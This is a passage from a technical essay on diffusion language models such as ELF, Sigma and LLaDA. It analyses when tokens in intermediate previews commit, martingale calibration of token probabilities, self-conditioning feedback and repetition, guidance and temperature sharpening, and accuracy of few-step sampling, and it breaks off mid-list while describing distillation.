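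*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA, a masked model, during three runs of 32 steps on Wikipedia text. It used probes, small classifiers that try to recover information from a model's internal state. Coarse linguistic labels were easier to recover than exact words throughout the run. This does not by itself show that the labels emerge first, because guessing one of a few categories is easier than guessing one of many words at any stage. Showing that would require the labels to approach their final accuracy at an earlier step than the words do. The set of words also included some that the probe had not seen in training, so the study compares only which score was higher, not by how much.

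## How early the final words appear and how often they change

The analysis of Sigma's blocks ranked positions by the order in which they settled. Someone who reads previews also needs to know how far into the run the words settle, and how often a word changes after it looks settled.

### Measuring stability

Suppose a run of six denoiser calls ends in "The kettle is hot", and the last word of its six previews is "the", "cold", "hot", "cold", "hot" and "hot". The final word first appears at the third call. The commitment step is the fifth call, the first from which the decoded token always equals the final token. The word changes four times.

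Agreement is the share of positions in the whole text whose decoded token at a given step equals the final token. In the example, the last position counts towards agreement at the third call, although it has not yet committed. Committed positions always count, so agreement is never lower than the share of positions that have committed. The difference between the two is the share of positions that currently match their final token but will change and later change back.

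These measures depend on which previews a team records. A team that kept only the first, third and fifth previews would see "the", "hot" and "hot", and count one change and a commitment at the third call. Padding after the end of a text also affects the averages, because it may settle at a different time from the words.

Nobody can identify a commitment step until the run has ended, and even a late preview can differ from the final text. In a masked diffusion run from *Time Is a Feature* (2025), the predicted answer to a mathematics problem was correct at step 55 of 64 (25) but wrong at the end (2). Across four datasets, the correct answer appeared at some step noticeably more often than in the final text.

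Words that commit early can still be wrong. In a LLaDA run from *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, 62.2% of the tokens that committed at the first step were correct, compared with 30.9% of those that committed in steps 5 to 9 and 49.3% of those that committed later.

### Arithmetic answers that settle at the first call

In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained ELF-B, the smallest ELF model, on the arithmetic game Countdown. The prompt gives four or five integers and a target, and the model has to reach the target using each integer at most once. For the integers 12, 5, 4 and 3 and the target 25, a correct answer is "12-5=7, 4\*7=28, 28-3=25".

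Decoding the clean estimate at every call showed that 86% of positions committed at the first call and 90% had committed by the third. The remaining positions committed at an even rate over the rest of the run. By contrast, when ELF-B writes open-ended text without a prompt, only 1.0% of the tokens in its first decoded estimate match the final text.

The first call receives pure noise, so an ideal network's first prediction would depend only on the prompt. For such a network, the 86% would measure how predictable Countdown answers are from the prompt alone.

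The rigid answer format probably explains much of the figure. The model has 56 positions for its answer. If each number and symbol is one token, the example fills about 17 of them and a five-integer problem fills about 23. Padding presumably takes up the rest. The 14% of positions that commit after the first call amount to about eight.

Of the 17 tokens in the example, the format supplies three equals signs and two commas, and the prompt supplies the final 25, which leaves 11 for the model to choose. If the 86% includes padding, the eight late positions could account for most of those 11. If it excludes padding, only two or three of the 17 tokens reach their final values late, so the network must fix several operands and operators at the first call.

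Running each problem with several seeds would help to separate these cases. If the finished answers from different seeds share about 86% of their tokens, the prompt and format are enough to explain the result. A much smaller overlap would mean that the network uses each run's noise to choose words straight away. Han and colleagues conclude that the network chooses most words at the first call and that self-conditioning carries them forward. Their figures were identical at three settings for how much new noise the sampler adds, which fits either explanation.

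### Most words can be final while the outcome is open

Han and colleagues also trained a copy of the network, called a critic, to predict from an intermediate state whether the final answer will be correct. They gave it eight runs on the same problem, some successful and some not, and measured how often the run it rated most likely to succeed was in fact successful. The other tasks were Sudoku, Game24 (reach 24 from four numbers) and Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying.

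| Task | Random choice | First step | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 32% | 35% | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 53% | 55% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Knights and Knaves | 53% | 58% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Game24 | 53% | 57% | 80% | 96% | 99% |

On Countdown, the critic does barely better than chance at the first step, although most positions have already committed by then. Its accuracy rises mainly between steps 4 and 8 of a 16-step run, after nine-tenths of the positions have committed. One wrong number makes the whole answer wrong, so the few positions still open can determine the result. A preview can therefore contain most of the final tokens but give little indication of whether the answer will be right.

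At the first step, the critic's predictions on Sudoku already had a correlation of 0.48 with success across different puzzles, although the critic could hardly choose between runs on the same puzzle. This is probably because it can tell easy puzzles from hard ones by their prompts. A monitor that seems to predict success from the first preview may also be detecting how hard the problem is from its prompt.

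### Open-ended text settles late and gradually

Du and Ma followed ELF-B as it generated text without a prompt in 32 steps, numbered 0 to 31. Besides agreement, they measured the final token's margin, which is the decoder's score for that token minus its highest score for any other token. The margin is negative when another token scores higher. The table gives the margin's 10th percentile, which nine-tenths of positions exceed.

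| Step | Agreement with the final text | Final token's margin, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | −19.4 |
| 20 | 76.2% | −10.4 |
| 24 | 89.5% | 0.76 |
| 31 | 99.96% | 12.57 |

Agreement at step 0 is probably lower than it would be if every predicted token were "the", which makes up several per cent of English text. At step 20, nearly a quarter of the tokens still differ from the final text, and many of the eventual tokens are far behind the predicted ones. Varied vocabulary is a poor sign that the words are final, because by step 16 the previews' vocabulary is already almost as varied as that of finished texts, with an entropy of about 5.0 compared with about 5.2.

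Du and Ma measured how sharp the transition is using the agreement between ELF's decoder and nearest-embedding lookup. Agreement took 63.5% of the run to rise from 10% to 90%, and almost the same share with the deterministic sampler. This rise is gradual, but it is an average over many words, so each word could still switch abruptly if different words switched at different times.

Larger models settle earlier. Du and Ma recorded when the 10th percentile of another margin, the gap between the decoder's two highest scores, passed 8. In 32-step runs, this happened 85% of the way through for ELF-B, 74% for the medium model and 66% for the large one. In 64-step runs, the figures fell to 73%, 67% and 58%. ELF-B still needed more computation to settle in the longer run, about 46 calls compared with about 27.

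Text that settles earlier is not necessarily better. With ELF-B's usual random sampler, the average position committed 87.6% of the way through, and the text had a perplexity of 23.85. With the deterministic sampler, the average position committed slightly earlier, at 85.1%, but the text had a perplexity of 45.31. These averages include positions after the end of the text, which may be why they are later than expected from the agreement figures. A distilled version of ELF-B committed much earlier, at 50.4% of a 32-step run compared with 85.8% for its teacher model, and its text had slightly lower perplexity.

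### Numbers and rare words

In Du and Ma's runs, 94.7% of all positions reached a margin of 8 between the two highest scores and kept it until the end, compared with only 79.8% of numbers and 81.4% of rare tokens. Digits can replace one another in most sentences, so context often does little to show which one is right, and the decoder may need a very accurate vector to separate them.

LLaDA showed the opposite pattern, committing content words before function words and punctuation. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* reports that the model committed numbers earliest, after 3.37 steps on average, followed by nouns (4.07), verbs (4.46), function words (4.92) and punctuation (4.97). These differences are small for a run of 32 steps.

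The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. LLaDA's result measures when the final token appears for good, and ELF's measures the decoder's confidence. In the ELF runs, 99.96% of positions showed their final token in the last preview. Some numbers may have held their final value for many steps while the decoder rated another digit almost as likely. Such a number looks settled in the previews, but a small change in the vector could still replace it.

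### Using internal signals to judge a run

Du and Ma tested whether measurements taken during a run predict the quality of the finished text, measured by its perplexity under GPT-2 Large. One such measurement, how much self-conditioning changes the clean estimate, was related to perplexity, but the relationship depended on the model and the part of the run. In ELF-B, runs with a larger peak change tended to end in text with lower perplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.42 over three sets of 1,024 texts. The correlation was −0.25 in the medium model. In the large model, a higher average change in the middle of the run went with higher perplexity.

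The decoder's margin is more useful for judging a preview. Any signal that grows during a run will seem to predict how well a preview agrees with the final text, because later previews agree more. Du and Ma avoided this problem by comparing 64 runs at the same step. They first predicted each preview's agreement from the decoder's entropy, the self-conditioning change and the size of the latest update. Adding the 10th-percentile margin explained a further 18 percentage points of the variation in agreement at step 16. Adding it also improved their prediction of perplexity in a separate set of 128 texts, while adding the average margin did not. The least certain words in a preview are apparently a better guide than the average certainty across all its words.

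They then used this margin to stop runs early, ending a run once the 10th-percentile margin had stayed above a threshold for a few consecutive steps. They applied this rule to 512 texts from ELF-B with a limit of 64 steps.

| Rule | Average denoiser calls | Agreement with the full run | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 64 | 100% | 18.38 |
| Stop at a margin of 12 | 53.1 | 96.9% | 18.45 |
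| Stop at a margin of 8 | 45.4 | 92.5% | 19.28 |

The stricter rule saves 17% of the steps with almost no loss of fluency, but it changes about 31 of every 1,000 tokens, and one cannot tell from the perplexity whether these include a name or a digit. The same threshold saved 23% of the steps in the medium model and 27% in the large one. When Du and Ma chose thresholds on half of the texts and tested them on the other half, the savings were nearly the same.

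Early stopping used fewer steps but took longer, at 44.0 seconds against 25.3 for a full run without monitoring, because the rule requires decoding every preview. In some cases, stopping at a fixed step works about as well as the margin rule.

A rule that stops a whole text at once has to wait for the slowest words if every word is to be final. If each of 1,000 words independently has a 99.9% chance of having committed, the chance that all of them have is only 37%. A rule based on the 10th percentile ignores the worst tenth of positions, so it can stop while some words are still wrong.

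### How often an ideal model would change its words

Some revision is unavoidable because an early state leaves several words possible. To tell whether a model revises too much, we need to know how much an ideal model would revise.

Let p_k be the probability at step k that a position's final word is "hot", given the current noisy state. Assume an exact network and a random sampler that exactly reverses the noising process, which DDPM approaches as its steps get small. Then

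E[p_{k+1} | state at step k] = p_k

The probability is therefore a martingale, as the posterior mean is. If "hot" were likely to gain support at the next step, an exact network would already have given it a higher probability. At the end of the run, the probability is 1 if the word is "hot" and 0 if it is not. Applying the equation step by step up to the end gives

P(final word is "hot" | state at step k) = p_k

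A word that the preview shows at 0.6 is therefore final in 60% of runs.

*Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) derives the same sampling equation as time-reversed diffusion, starting from a random probability distribution that must be a martingale and narrow to a single outcome. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023) states that this process, called stochastic localization, is equivalent to time-reversed diffusion after a change of time scale. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* applies stochastic localization to token embeddings.

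In this ideal case, a word's history adds no information beyond its current probability. A word that has led for 20 steps and is now at 60% is no more likely to be the final word than one that has just appeared at 60%. Even very likely words sometimes become less likely. Let q be the chance that a word at 0.9 later drops to 0.5 or below. If it never drops that far, it must end at 1. Its average probability has to stay at 0.9, so 0.9 ≤ 0.5q + (1 − q), which gives q ≤ 0.2. Up to one in five such words can therefore drop to 0.5 or below without any fault in the model.

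The martingale property also fixes the expected amount of movement. If the probability starts at p_0, then

E[Σ_k (p_{k+1} − p_k)²] = p_0(1 − p_0)

Each change averages zero whatever happened before it, so the products of different changes also average zero. The expected sum of squared changes therefore equals the expected square of the overall change. From 0.6, the overall change is +0.4 in 60% of runs and −0.6 in the other 40%:

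0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

The total doesn't depend on how the evidence arrives. Suppose the first step moves the probability from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances, and the second step reveals the word. The first squared change is 0.09. The second averages 0.09 after a move to 0.9 and 0.21 after a move to 0.3, or 0.15 overall. The total is again 0.24.

The number of word changes has no such fixed value. When two words each have a probability near 50%, the more likely word can change many times, and shorter steps allow more of these changes. Squared changes in probability are therefore better for comparing runs of different lengths.

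### Finding needless revision

The benchmark does not apply to deterministic sampling. A DDIM state fixes the final text, so the true chance that "hot" is final is either 0 or 1, whatever probability the preview shows. At a position with only two possible words, equally common and unaffected by context, DDIM always ends on the word that is currently ahead, so a word at 0.6 is final in every run. Its probability rises smoothly, and small changes contribute little when squared. The squares of forty changes of 0.01 add up to 0.004, far below the benchmark of 0.24. This small total is a result of the sampler and is not evidence of a good network.

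A random sampler can also miss the benchmark. If it adds more noise than exact reversal requires, it erases evidence the preview was already based on. Words then change more often than their probabilities imply, even with an exact network. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, distinguishes between the error caused by finite step size and the error in the learned network. Either error can cause words predicted with probability 0.6 to appear in the final text more or less than 60% of the time.

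A researcher could use the model's own runs to check how well the network's probabilities forecast its output. They would choose a step in advance, collect all the words with probabilities between 0.55 and 0.65 at that step, and count how many appear in the final texts. If only 45% do, the probabilities are too high as forecasts. Choosing the step in hindsight, such as the one where each word's probability peaked, would make the test invalid.

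The amount of needless revision comes from a second calculation on the same runs:

excess movement = Σ_k (p_{k+1} − p_k)² − (p_K − p_0)²

where p_K is the probability at the end. Subtracting the overall change removes the effect of a starting probability that was too high or too low. A run that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1 has an excess of −0.08, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.7 to 1 has an excess of 0.18. Single runs vary in this way even with an ideal model, but the average over many runs should be zero.

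A positive average means later changes tend to undo earlier ones. An average of 0.16, for example, is equivalent to moving 0.28 away and back once in every run for no reason. A negative average means changes tend to continue in the same direction, so the network is slow to use available evidence. Plaid, LangFlow and Sigma produce token probabilities at every call, so both tests could use saved runs.

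The result would also affect how to read the previews. If words change often but the excess is near zero, the text is still undecided and the latest probabilities are the best forecast. If the excess is large, the previews shift too far from step to step, and averaging the last few may predict the final words better than the latest one alone.

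## How sampling methods change the estimate

The probabilities in a preview can predict the finished text only if the sampler uses the estimate they belong to. Many samplers first change that estimate, for example by exaggerating it, pushing it away from a second prediction or replacing it with the embeddings of actual words. Most also pass an estimate back to the network at the next call. One sampling step can therefore involve several versions of the clean estimate, which may decode to different words.

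Han and colleagues describe the random sampler in ELF's released code, which mixes new noise into the state before each call to the network. In the 64-step setting they use for three of their four tasks, the network receives one-eighth of the current state plus seven-eighths new noise. The sampler then uses the resulting estimate to compute a much cleaner state, and the code saves the two together. Each saved estimate therefore came from a far noisier input than the state saved with it.

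### Feeding the previous estimate back

A denoiser has to be trained for self-conditioning, because an ordinary one has no input for an earlier estimate. For Sigma, Yang and colleagues run the network twice on a quarter of the training examples. The first pass receives the noisy state, with zeros in place of the earlier estimate. The second pass receives the same noisy state plus the estimate from the first, and only the second pass updates the weights. The other examples get a single pass with zeros, so the network learns to work with or without the extra input. This adds about 8% to training compute.

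Hu and colleagues supply the estimate in half of ELF's denoising examples but always replace it with zeros in the decoding mode. Earlier estimates therefore affect an ELF preview only through the vectors it is decoded from.

During sampling, the network's previous estimate takes the place of the first pass, so it comes from a noisier state than the current one.

An ideal network would gain nothing from receiving its previous estimate as input. In training, the first estimate comes from the same noisy state as the second, so it adds no information. In exact random sampling, the current state already contains all the information about the text that was in the previous, noisier state, because the forward process makes noisier states by adding noise to cleaner ones. Self-conditioning presumably helps real networks because each call can build on the previous call's computation.

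The age of the reused estimate matters most in runs with few steps, because the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) changes more between steps. On Diffusion-LM's square-root schedule with evenly spaced steps, the SNR at t = 0.6 is about 0.4% higher than that of the state that produced the reused estimate in a run of 1,000 steps, and about 2.5 times as high in a run of five.

In *FastDiSS*, Nguyen-Cong, Kieu and Thanh-Tung (2026) compared the usual reused estimate with one recomputed at the current step, which doubles the number of model calls. They tested both on German-to-English translation. With recomputed estimates, quality was steady above 20 steps and fell only slightly between 20 steps and 5. In short runs, quality was clearly lower with reused estimates than with recomputed ones. Errors also build up, because an inaccurate estimate makes the next one less accurate.

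Their remedy makes the first training pass work from a noisier input:

z′_t = α_t λ_t x + σ_t √(1 + γ_t²) ε

Here λ_t is between 0.9 and 0.95, and γ_t is between 0.15 and 0.35. Together they lower the SNR by about a fifth. The second pass still receives the normal state, so the network learns to correct an estimate that is slightly out of date. The full method scored 32.46 BLEU with five steps and 32.81 with 20, choosing among ten candidate translations in both cases. The method also adds extra noise to tokens the network already recovers, so the perturbed estimates may not fully explain the small difference.

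### Can an early guess carry itself forward?

Suppose the first estimate favors "hot". On the next call, the network receives that estimate along with a state that is still almost pure noise. If the network relies heavily on the estimate, it will favor "hot" again, and the word can persist without new evidence.

Han and colleagues infer that something like this happens on Countdown, where most positions commit at the first call. This is plausible because when their sampler replaces seven-eighths of the state with noise, the previous estimate is the only full-strength record of the text so far. The three noise settings that gave identical commitment figures would keep 75%, 50% and 12.5% of the state at each step of a 16-step run. If the words stayed fixed mainly because of the noisy state, replacing more of it should have caused more changes.

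The paper's tests of the critic, the network that predicts whether an answer will be correct, support the same conclusion. On Game24, the critic's predictions correlated with success at 0.93 when its input included the previous estimate and at 0.53 when it did not. Without the estimate, the run it rated highest succeeded 59% of the time, barely above the 55% expected by chance. The denoiser receives the same two inputs as the critic, so the previous estimate gives it information that is hard to extract from the noisy state. The tests show that this information is available to the denoiser, but they don't show that the denoiser copies its earlier words.

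Du and Ma set this input to zero during steps 0 to 5 in 256 matched runs of ELF-B generating text without a prompt. Agreement with the final text rose above chance no later than in the normal runs, and at step 10 it was almost the same in both sets, 20.8% and 20.5%. The early estimates were evidently not needed to get the text started.

I don't think this refutes the inference about Countdown.

ELF-B's first estimate of open-ended text matches only 1% of the final tokens, so there was little to carry forward. A Countdown prompt, by contrast, determines much of the answer at once. Du and Ma also restored the input at step 6, before most words had appeared. A more direct test would zero the input on Countdown from the second call onwards and count how many of the first estimate's words remain in the answer. Swapping the estimates of two runs on the same problem would be better still, because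 it would show whether each answer follows its own noisy state or the other run's estimate.

### Feedback and repetition

Repetition is the clearest evidence that feedback shapes the text. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of four-word sequences in a text that had already appeared in it. The average for ELF-B was 7.28%. Nine in ten of its texts exceeded 1.92%, a level that only one in twenty BBC news articles exceeds.

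When the self-conditioning input was multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged, repetition rose with the factor. A model trained without self-conditioning produced almost no repetition.

Their explanation treats self-conditioning as a feedback loop. Let u_k be the clean estimate at step k, averaged over all positions, and let u\* be a point that the feedback alone would leave unchanged. Near that point,

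u_{k+1} − u\* ≈ J(u_k − u\*) + f_k

The matrix J describes how a change in the fed-back estimate affects the next estimate, and f_k is the push from the rest of the denoising process. Feedback fades faster along some directions than others. If a fraction μ of a deviation remains after each step, a constant push f eventually builds up to f/(1 − μ), which is 2f when μ = 0.5 and 10f when μ = 0.9. A small but steady bias can therefore become large along the direction where feedback fades most slowly.

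In ELF, one direction came to dominate the feedback as the run progressed, and texts whose estimates lay further along that direction were more repetitive. Zhang and colleagues decoded intermediate states and found that repetition rose quickly and then leveled off.

To reduce repetition, they generated 4,096 texts and subtracted the average feedback in the least repetitive quarter from the average in the most repetitive quarter. They scaled this difference to length 1 and subtracted half of it from the fed-back estimate at every step. ELF-B's repetition fell from 7.28% to 4.48%, with no loss on a grammar score. Repetition also fell from 3.98% to 2.72% in LangFlow and from 3.95% to 2.82% in Plaid, using directions estimated separately for each model. Random directions did not reliably reduce repetition.

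The intervention is stronger evidence than the theory, which describes only small deviations and assumes a symmetric J. The subtracted direction also only partly matches the measured dominant direction. After the intervention, 74% of ELF-B's texts still exceeded the news threshold for repetition. All the texts were generated without a prompt, so the effect may be weaker when a prompt constrains the answer.

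Each estimate is an input to the next, so a phrase that appears in ten previews in a row is not ten separate pieces of evidence. Generative perplexity won't reveal the problem either, because more repetitive texts got better (lower) scores, and ELF-B's perplexity rose when the intervention made its text less repetitive.

### Replacing the estimate with actual words

Clamping, which Li and colleagues introduced for Diffusion-LM, replaces the vector at each position with the nearest word embedding before the sampler uses it:

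z_s = α_s Clamp(x̂) + σ_s ε

This forces a choice at every step, which makes the predictions more precise and reduces rounding errors at the end.

Clamping increases the average squared error more when the word is less certain. In the kettle example, clamping moves the estimate from (0.66, 0.74) to "hot" at (0.6, 0.8). The error rises from 0.017 to 0.024, because the vector is exactly right 70% of the time but further off the other 30%. For a choice between two words, clamping to a word that has probability p multiplies the ideal estimate's error by 1/p. At 99% the increase is negligible, and clamping may well help a real network by removing the network's own small errors.

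Clamping can do more damage when words depend on each other. In the drinks example, the unclamped estimate still includes all three possible drinks. If clamping picks the impossible "hot coffee", Diffusion-LM's next state contains only the embeddings of those two words plus noise, because its sampler discards the old state. The sampler can still reach the other drinks if the noise is strong, but it may not be able to if the noise is weak.

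Li and colleagues have doubts about clamping in the early steps, so they suggest tuning the step at which it begins. However, clamping at every step did little harm.

### Guidance and temperature

Sigma's sampler can alter the estimate in three other ways. Classifier-free guidance uses two predictions for the same noisy block. The first, x̂_c, takes the prompt and the finished blocks into account, and the second, x̂_∅, ignores them. The guided estimate is

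x̂_w = x̂_∅ + w(x̂_c − x̂_∅)

With w = 1, this equals x̂_c. A larger w exaggerates the difference the context makes. Sigma needs no special training for this, because its pretraining sequences often start in the middle of a document, where the first block has no context. Yang and colleagues compute both predictions in a single pass, which takes less than 5% longer.

Score temperature, an idea they take from Dieleman and colleagues, exaggerates the difference between the estimate and the noisy vector, scaled back up to z_t/α_t:

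x̂_τ = z_t/α_t + (1/τ)(x̂ − z_t/α_t)

Here τ is at most 1, and smaller values sharpen more. Substituting this into the DDIM rule gives

z_s = (α_s/α_t) z_t + (1/τ)(α_s − α_t σ_s/σ_t)(x̂ − z_t/α_t)

Apart from rescaling the old state, the sampler moves in the same direction as before, but 1/τ times as far.

Logit temperature changes the token probabilities before the model averages the embeddings. If ℓ_v is the network's score for token v,

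x̂_T = Σ_v softmax(ℓ/T)_v e_v

At T = 1/5, the kettle example's 70% for "hot" becomes 98.6%. As T approaches zero, the most probable word's weight approaches 100%, so the estimate approaches that word's embedding. Diffusion-LM's clamping instead replaces the estimate with the nearest word embedding.

### A guided estimate can leave the range of real embeddings

With logit temperature, the estimate is still a weighted average of embeddings, so it stays within their convex hull. Guidance and score temperature extrapolate, so they can move the estimate outside it.

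Suppose "The kettle is" is finished and the model only has to generate the last word. The vocabulary contains just "hot", "cold" and "Tuesday", all equally common. Without context, the noisy vector (0.76, −0.32) favors "Tuesday". The table shows the weight on each word's embedding.

| Word | With context | Without context | Guided, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 70% | 25% | 160% |
| cold | 30% | 31% | 28% |
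| Tuesday | 0% | 44% | −88% |

The guided weights add up to 100%, but they are not probabilities. They give the vector (0.48, 1.98), whose length is about 2, while every embedding in Sigma has length 1. If the vocabulary also included "loud" at (0.24, 0.97), nearest-embedding lookup would select it even if both predictions gave it zero probability.

Sigma's actual settings go further. With 32 deterministic steps, it uses w = 3 and τ = 0.3, which combine to

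x̂ = 10 x̂_c − 6.7 x̂_∅ − 2.3 z_t/α_t

In this example, the result is a vector with a length of about 8, which makes sense as a large step in some direction but not as a prediction of the text.

### How sharpening affects accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested these methods on GSM8K with the 3B version of Sigma that lacks the penalty for spreading out its embeddings. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at different logit temperatures.

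| Sampler | T = 1 (unsharpened) | T = 1/2 | T = 1/5 | Snapped to single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 random steps, no guidance or score temperature | 52.44 | 76.88 | 79.11 | 78.61 |
| 64 deterministic steps, τ = 0.3, no guidance | 68.18 | 77.60 | 76.13 | 71.83 |
| 64 deterministic steps, τ = 0.3, guidance w = 5 | 83.19 | 81.44 | 79.96 | 76.84 |

In the first row, sharpening raises accuracy by more than 26 points, and snapping to single words at every step works almost as well as the best temperature. Unsharpened random sampling is meant to reproduce the model's whole distribution, including unlikely continuations, and one unlikely digit can make a solution wrong. Fresh noise at each step may also let the sampler undo a bad choice.

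Sharpening changes which texts the sampler tends to produce, and the benchmark rewards the most likely answer more than a faithful sample. The gain therefore does not mean that sharpened estimates are more accurate. For an ideal network, the unsharpened estimate has the lowest squared error at every step.

With guidance and deterministic steps, snapping lowers accuracy from 83.19% to 76.84%. The deterministic sampler alone can't explain the loss, since snapping still helps a little in the second row. Guidance has already sharpened the estimate, so snapping has less to improve. Guidance also multiplies the context-based prediction by five, including any mistake that snapping introduces. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

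Guiding the token scores before the softmax keeps the estimate within the range of real embeddings, because the softmax always gives valid probabilities, but it didn't improve results. With 256 random steps and no score temperature, it reached at most 76.76% on GSM8K, compared with 82.43% for guiding the embeddings. With 64 deterministic steps, the two methods were nearly equal, at 83.49% and 83.19%. An estimate outside the range of real embeddings can therefore preview the final text poorly and still steer the sampler well.

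Guidance can also amplify self-conditioning. Yang and colleagues removed the previous estimate from the second prediction's inputs but kept the context. On HumanEval with 256 random steps, this raised accuracy from 13.23% to at most 32.50%, while removing the context as well raised it to 46.95%. When ELF generates text without a prompt, its guidance uses the previous estimate as the condition. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues' intervention changed repetition most at high guidance strengths.

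### Which version to decode

For Sigma, the best default preview comes from x̂_c, the prediction with context but before guidance or score temperature. Its token probabilities are valid, and the sampler already computes them. Sigma also uses this output for self-conditioning and for choosing the final tokens. Decoding the guided vector would mix the network's prediction with how far the sampler is about to move.

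The default preview can still show a different word from the one the sampler is moving towards for a while. Suppose the network gives "hot" 55% and "cold" 45% with context, but 90% and 10% without it. The preview shows "hot", but with w = 3 the guided weights are −15% for "hot" and 115% for "cold", so the sampler moves towards "cold". Applying the same guidance to the token scores instead gives "cold" a valid probability of 98%. The sampler already has both sets of scores, so a monitor could show this second estimate with little extra computation wherever it differs from the default preview.

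Sharpening also makes the default probabilities less reliable as forecasts. If the sampler boosts whichever word is most probable, a word with a default probability of 70% may appear in the final text much more than 70% of the time. A calibration test therefore has to use the same guidance and temperature as the runs it will be applied to.

In Diffusion-LM, the preview of the clean text should come from the estimate before clamping. Nearest-embedding lookup gives the same words either way, but only the unclamped estimate shows how far the prediction at each position is from the nearest word embedding.

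Unguided estimates are harder to get from ELF, because its network learns guidance during training. It takes the guidance strength w as an input and returns an estimate with the guidance already included, so a normal run produces no unguided estimate to decode. An extra call with w = 1 on the same state should provide one. Han and colleagues ran ELF with w = 2, so their early commitment figures probably describe guided estimates, in which words that the prompt favors may settle sooner.

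## Using an early estimate as the finished draft

Many papers report how accurate a model is when it writes its answer in only a few denoiser calls. These scores may not reflect the quality of an early estimate taken from a longer run, because short and long runs pass through different noisy states and may lead to different texts.

### Why a short run is not an interrupted long run

Sigma's deterministic sampler spaces its steps evenly in the logarithm of the SNR, so the first step of a run with four steps per block covers the same range as the first 64 steps of a 256-step run. If both runs start from the same noise, their first estimates are identical before guidance. The four-step run crosses that range using only this estimate, while the 256-step run calls the network 63 more times and updates its estimate each time before it reaches the same SNR.

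After four calls, the short run has removed all its noise, while the long run is still close to pure noise and its preview is vague. At equal SNR, the long run's preview is probably better, because 64 estimates have shaped its state instead of one. Stopping a long run early, as Du and Ma did with ELF, also differs from a short run, because every step before the stop was small.

Earlier blocks add to the difference between a short run's output and a preview from a long run. In a short run, each block follows text that the model also wrote in a few steps, including its mistakes, while a preview in a long run follows blocks that had the full number of steps.

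The two runs also need different amounts of sharpening. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps*, analyze this for score temperature τ. Let y be the noisy vector divided by α_t. For K evenly spaced steps, the DDIM rule becomes

y_s = (1 − r/τ) y_t + (r/τ) x̂, where r = 1 − exp(−Γ/2K)

and Γ is the total change in the logarithm of the SNR. When τ = r, the new vector is the estimate itself. When τ is below r/2, each step flips the old vector's sign and makes it longer, so errors grow. Suppose that Γ is 16. Then r is 0.03 for 256 steps and 0.86 for four, and a temperature of 0.1, which is safe in the long run, would multiply the old vector by −7.6 at every step of the short one. Yang and colleagues tuned Sigma's settings separately for each number of steps, and the best temperature rose from 0.1 at 256 steps to 0.8 at four.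 A four-step run therefore sharpens its estimates much less than a long run does.

### Accuracy by number of steps

The table shows percentage accuracy for deterministic sampling with the 3B models. The averages cover six benchmarks, two in mathematics and four in Python programming. The unregularized model lacks the penalty that spreads out Sigma's embeddings.

| Steps per block | Sigma, average | Unregularized, average | Sigma, GSM8K | Sigma, HumanEval | Sigma, MBPP |
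|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.01 | 7.74 | 38.52 | 21.89 | 11.32 |
| 8 | 50.81 | 37.06 | 76.33 | 43.96 | 34.54 |
| 16 | 60.52 | 55.17 | 82.74 | 52.20 | 48.28 |
| 32 | 63.40 | 60.41 | 84.48 | 55.37 | 53.00 |
| 256 | 64.70 | 63.88 | 85.73 | 55.43 | 57.40 |

Cutting the steps from 256 to 32 lowers Sigma's score by only 1.3 points, but cutting them from eight to four lowers it by almost 29. The unregularized model scores nearly as high as Sigma in long runs but only about a third as high at four steps. This fits the team's view that crowded embeddings do most harm when the steps are large. The larger 8B Sigma also does better with few steps, averaging 35.66 at four steps and 61.53 at eight.

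Reducing the number of steps lowers scores more on code than on arithmetic. With eight steps, Sigma keeps 89% of its 256-step score on GSM8K, 79% on HumanEval and 60% on MBPP. The difference is partly due to scoring. GSM8K's scorer checks only the last number in the response, so a garbled word in the explanation doesn't affect the score unless it throws off the calculation. The programming benchmarks run the code, so one missing bracket can make the whole program fail. HumanEval's scorer first extracts the longest valid piece of code from the response, but MBPP's doesn't, which may be why the MBPP score falls most. Yang and colleagues also report syntax errors on MBPP when there are few steps.

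A program usually contains more tokens that have to be right. If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the essential tokens are correct is 93% for 15 tokens and 61% for 100.

Short runs are also more likely to make the kind of mistake that produced "hot coffee", because the sampler has fewer chances to make the positions agree. For example, a program might add up its numbers in a variable called "total" and then return one called "result". Either name would work if used in both places, but mixing them makes the program crash. The same kind of mistake does less harm in a recipe, which is still usable if it switches from "kettle" to "teapot" halfway through.

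Keeping only the start of each block can help. Using the unregularized 3B model, Yang and colleagues denoised 32 positions, kept the first eight tokens, discarded the other 24 and began a new block after the eighth. With 16 steps per block, this took 64 steps for every 32 tokens kept and scored 64.70 on average, compared with 61.71 for spending 64 steps on a block and keeping all of it. The discarded positions are denoised again with more finished text before them. With only eight steps per block, the method scored 57.76, compared with 60.45 for keeping full blocks with the same computation, so even the start of a very rough draft is not reliable enough.

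### Training a student to finish in a few calls

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to generate text in a few calls instead of the many that the original model, the teacher, uses. Yang and colleagues use distribution matching, which trains the student to match the overall distribution of the teacher's texts without requiring both to produce the same text from the same noise.

The team first had the teacher write the targets. Using 256 random steps per block, with guidance and sharpening, it wrote four 32-token continuations for each of 65,536 passages from the pretraining data. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, and each training round has four stages:

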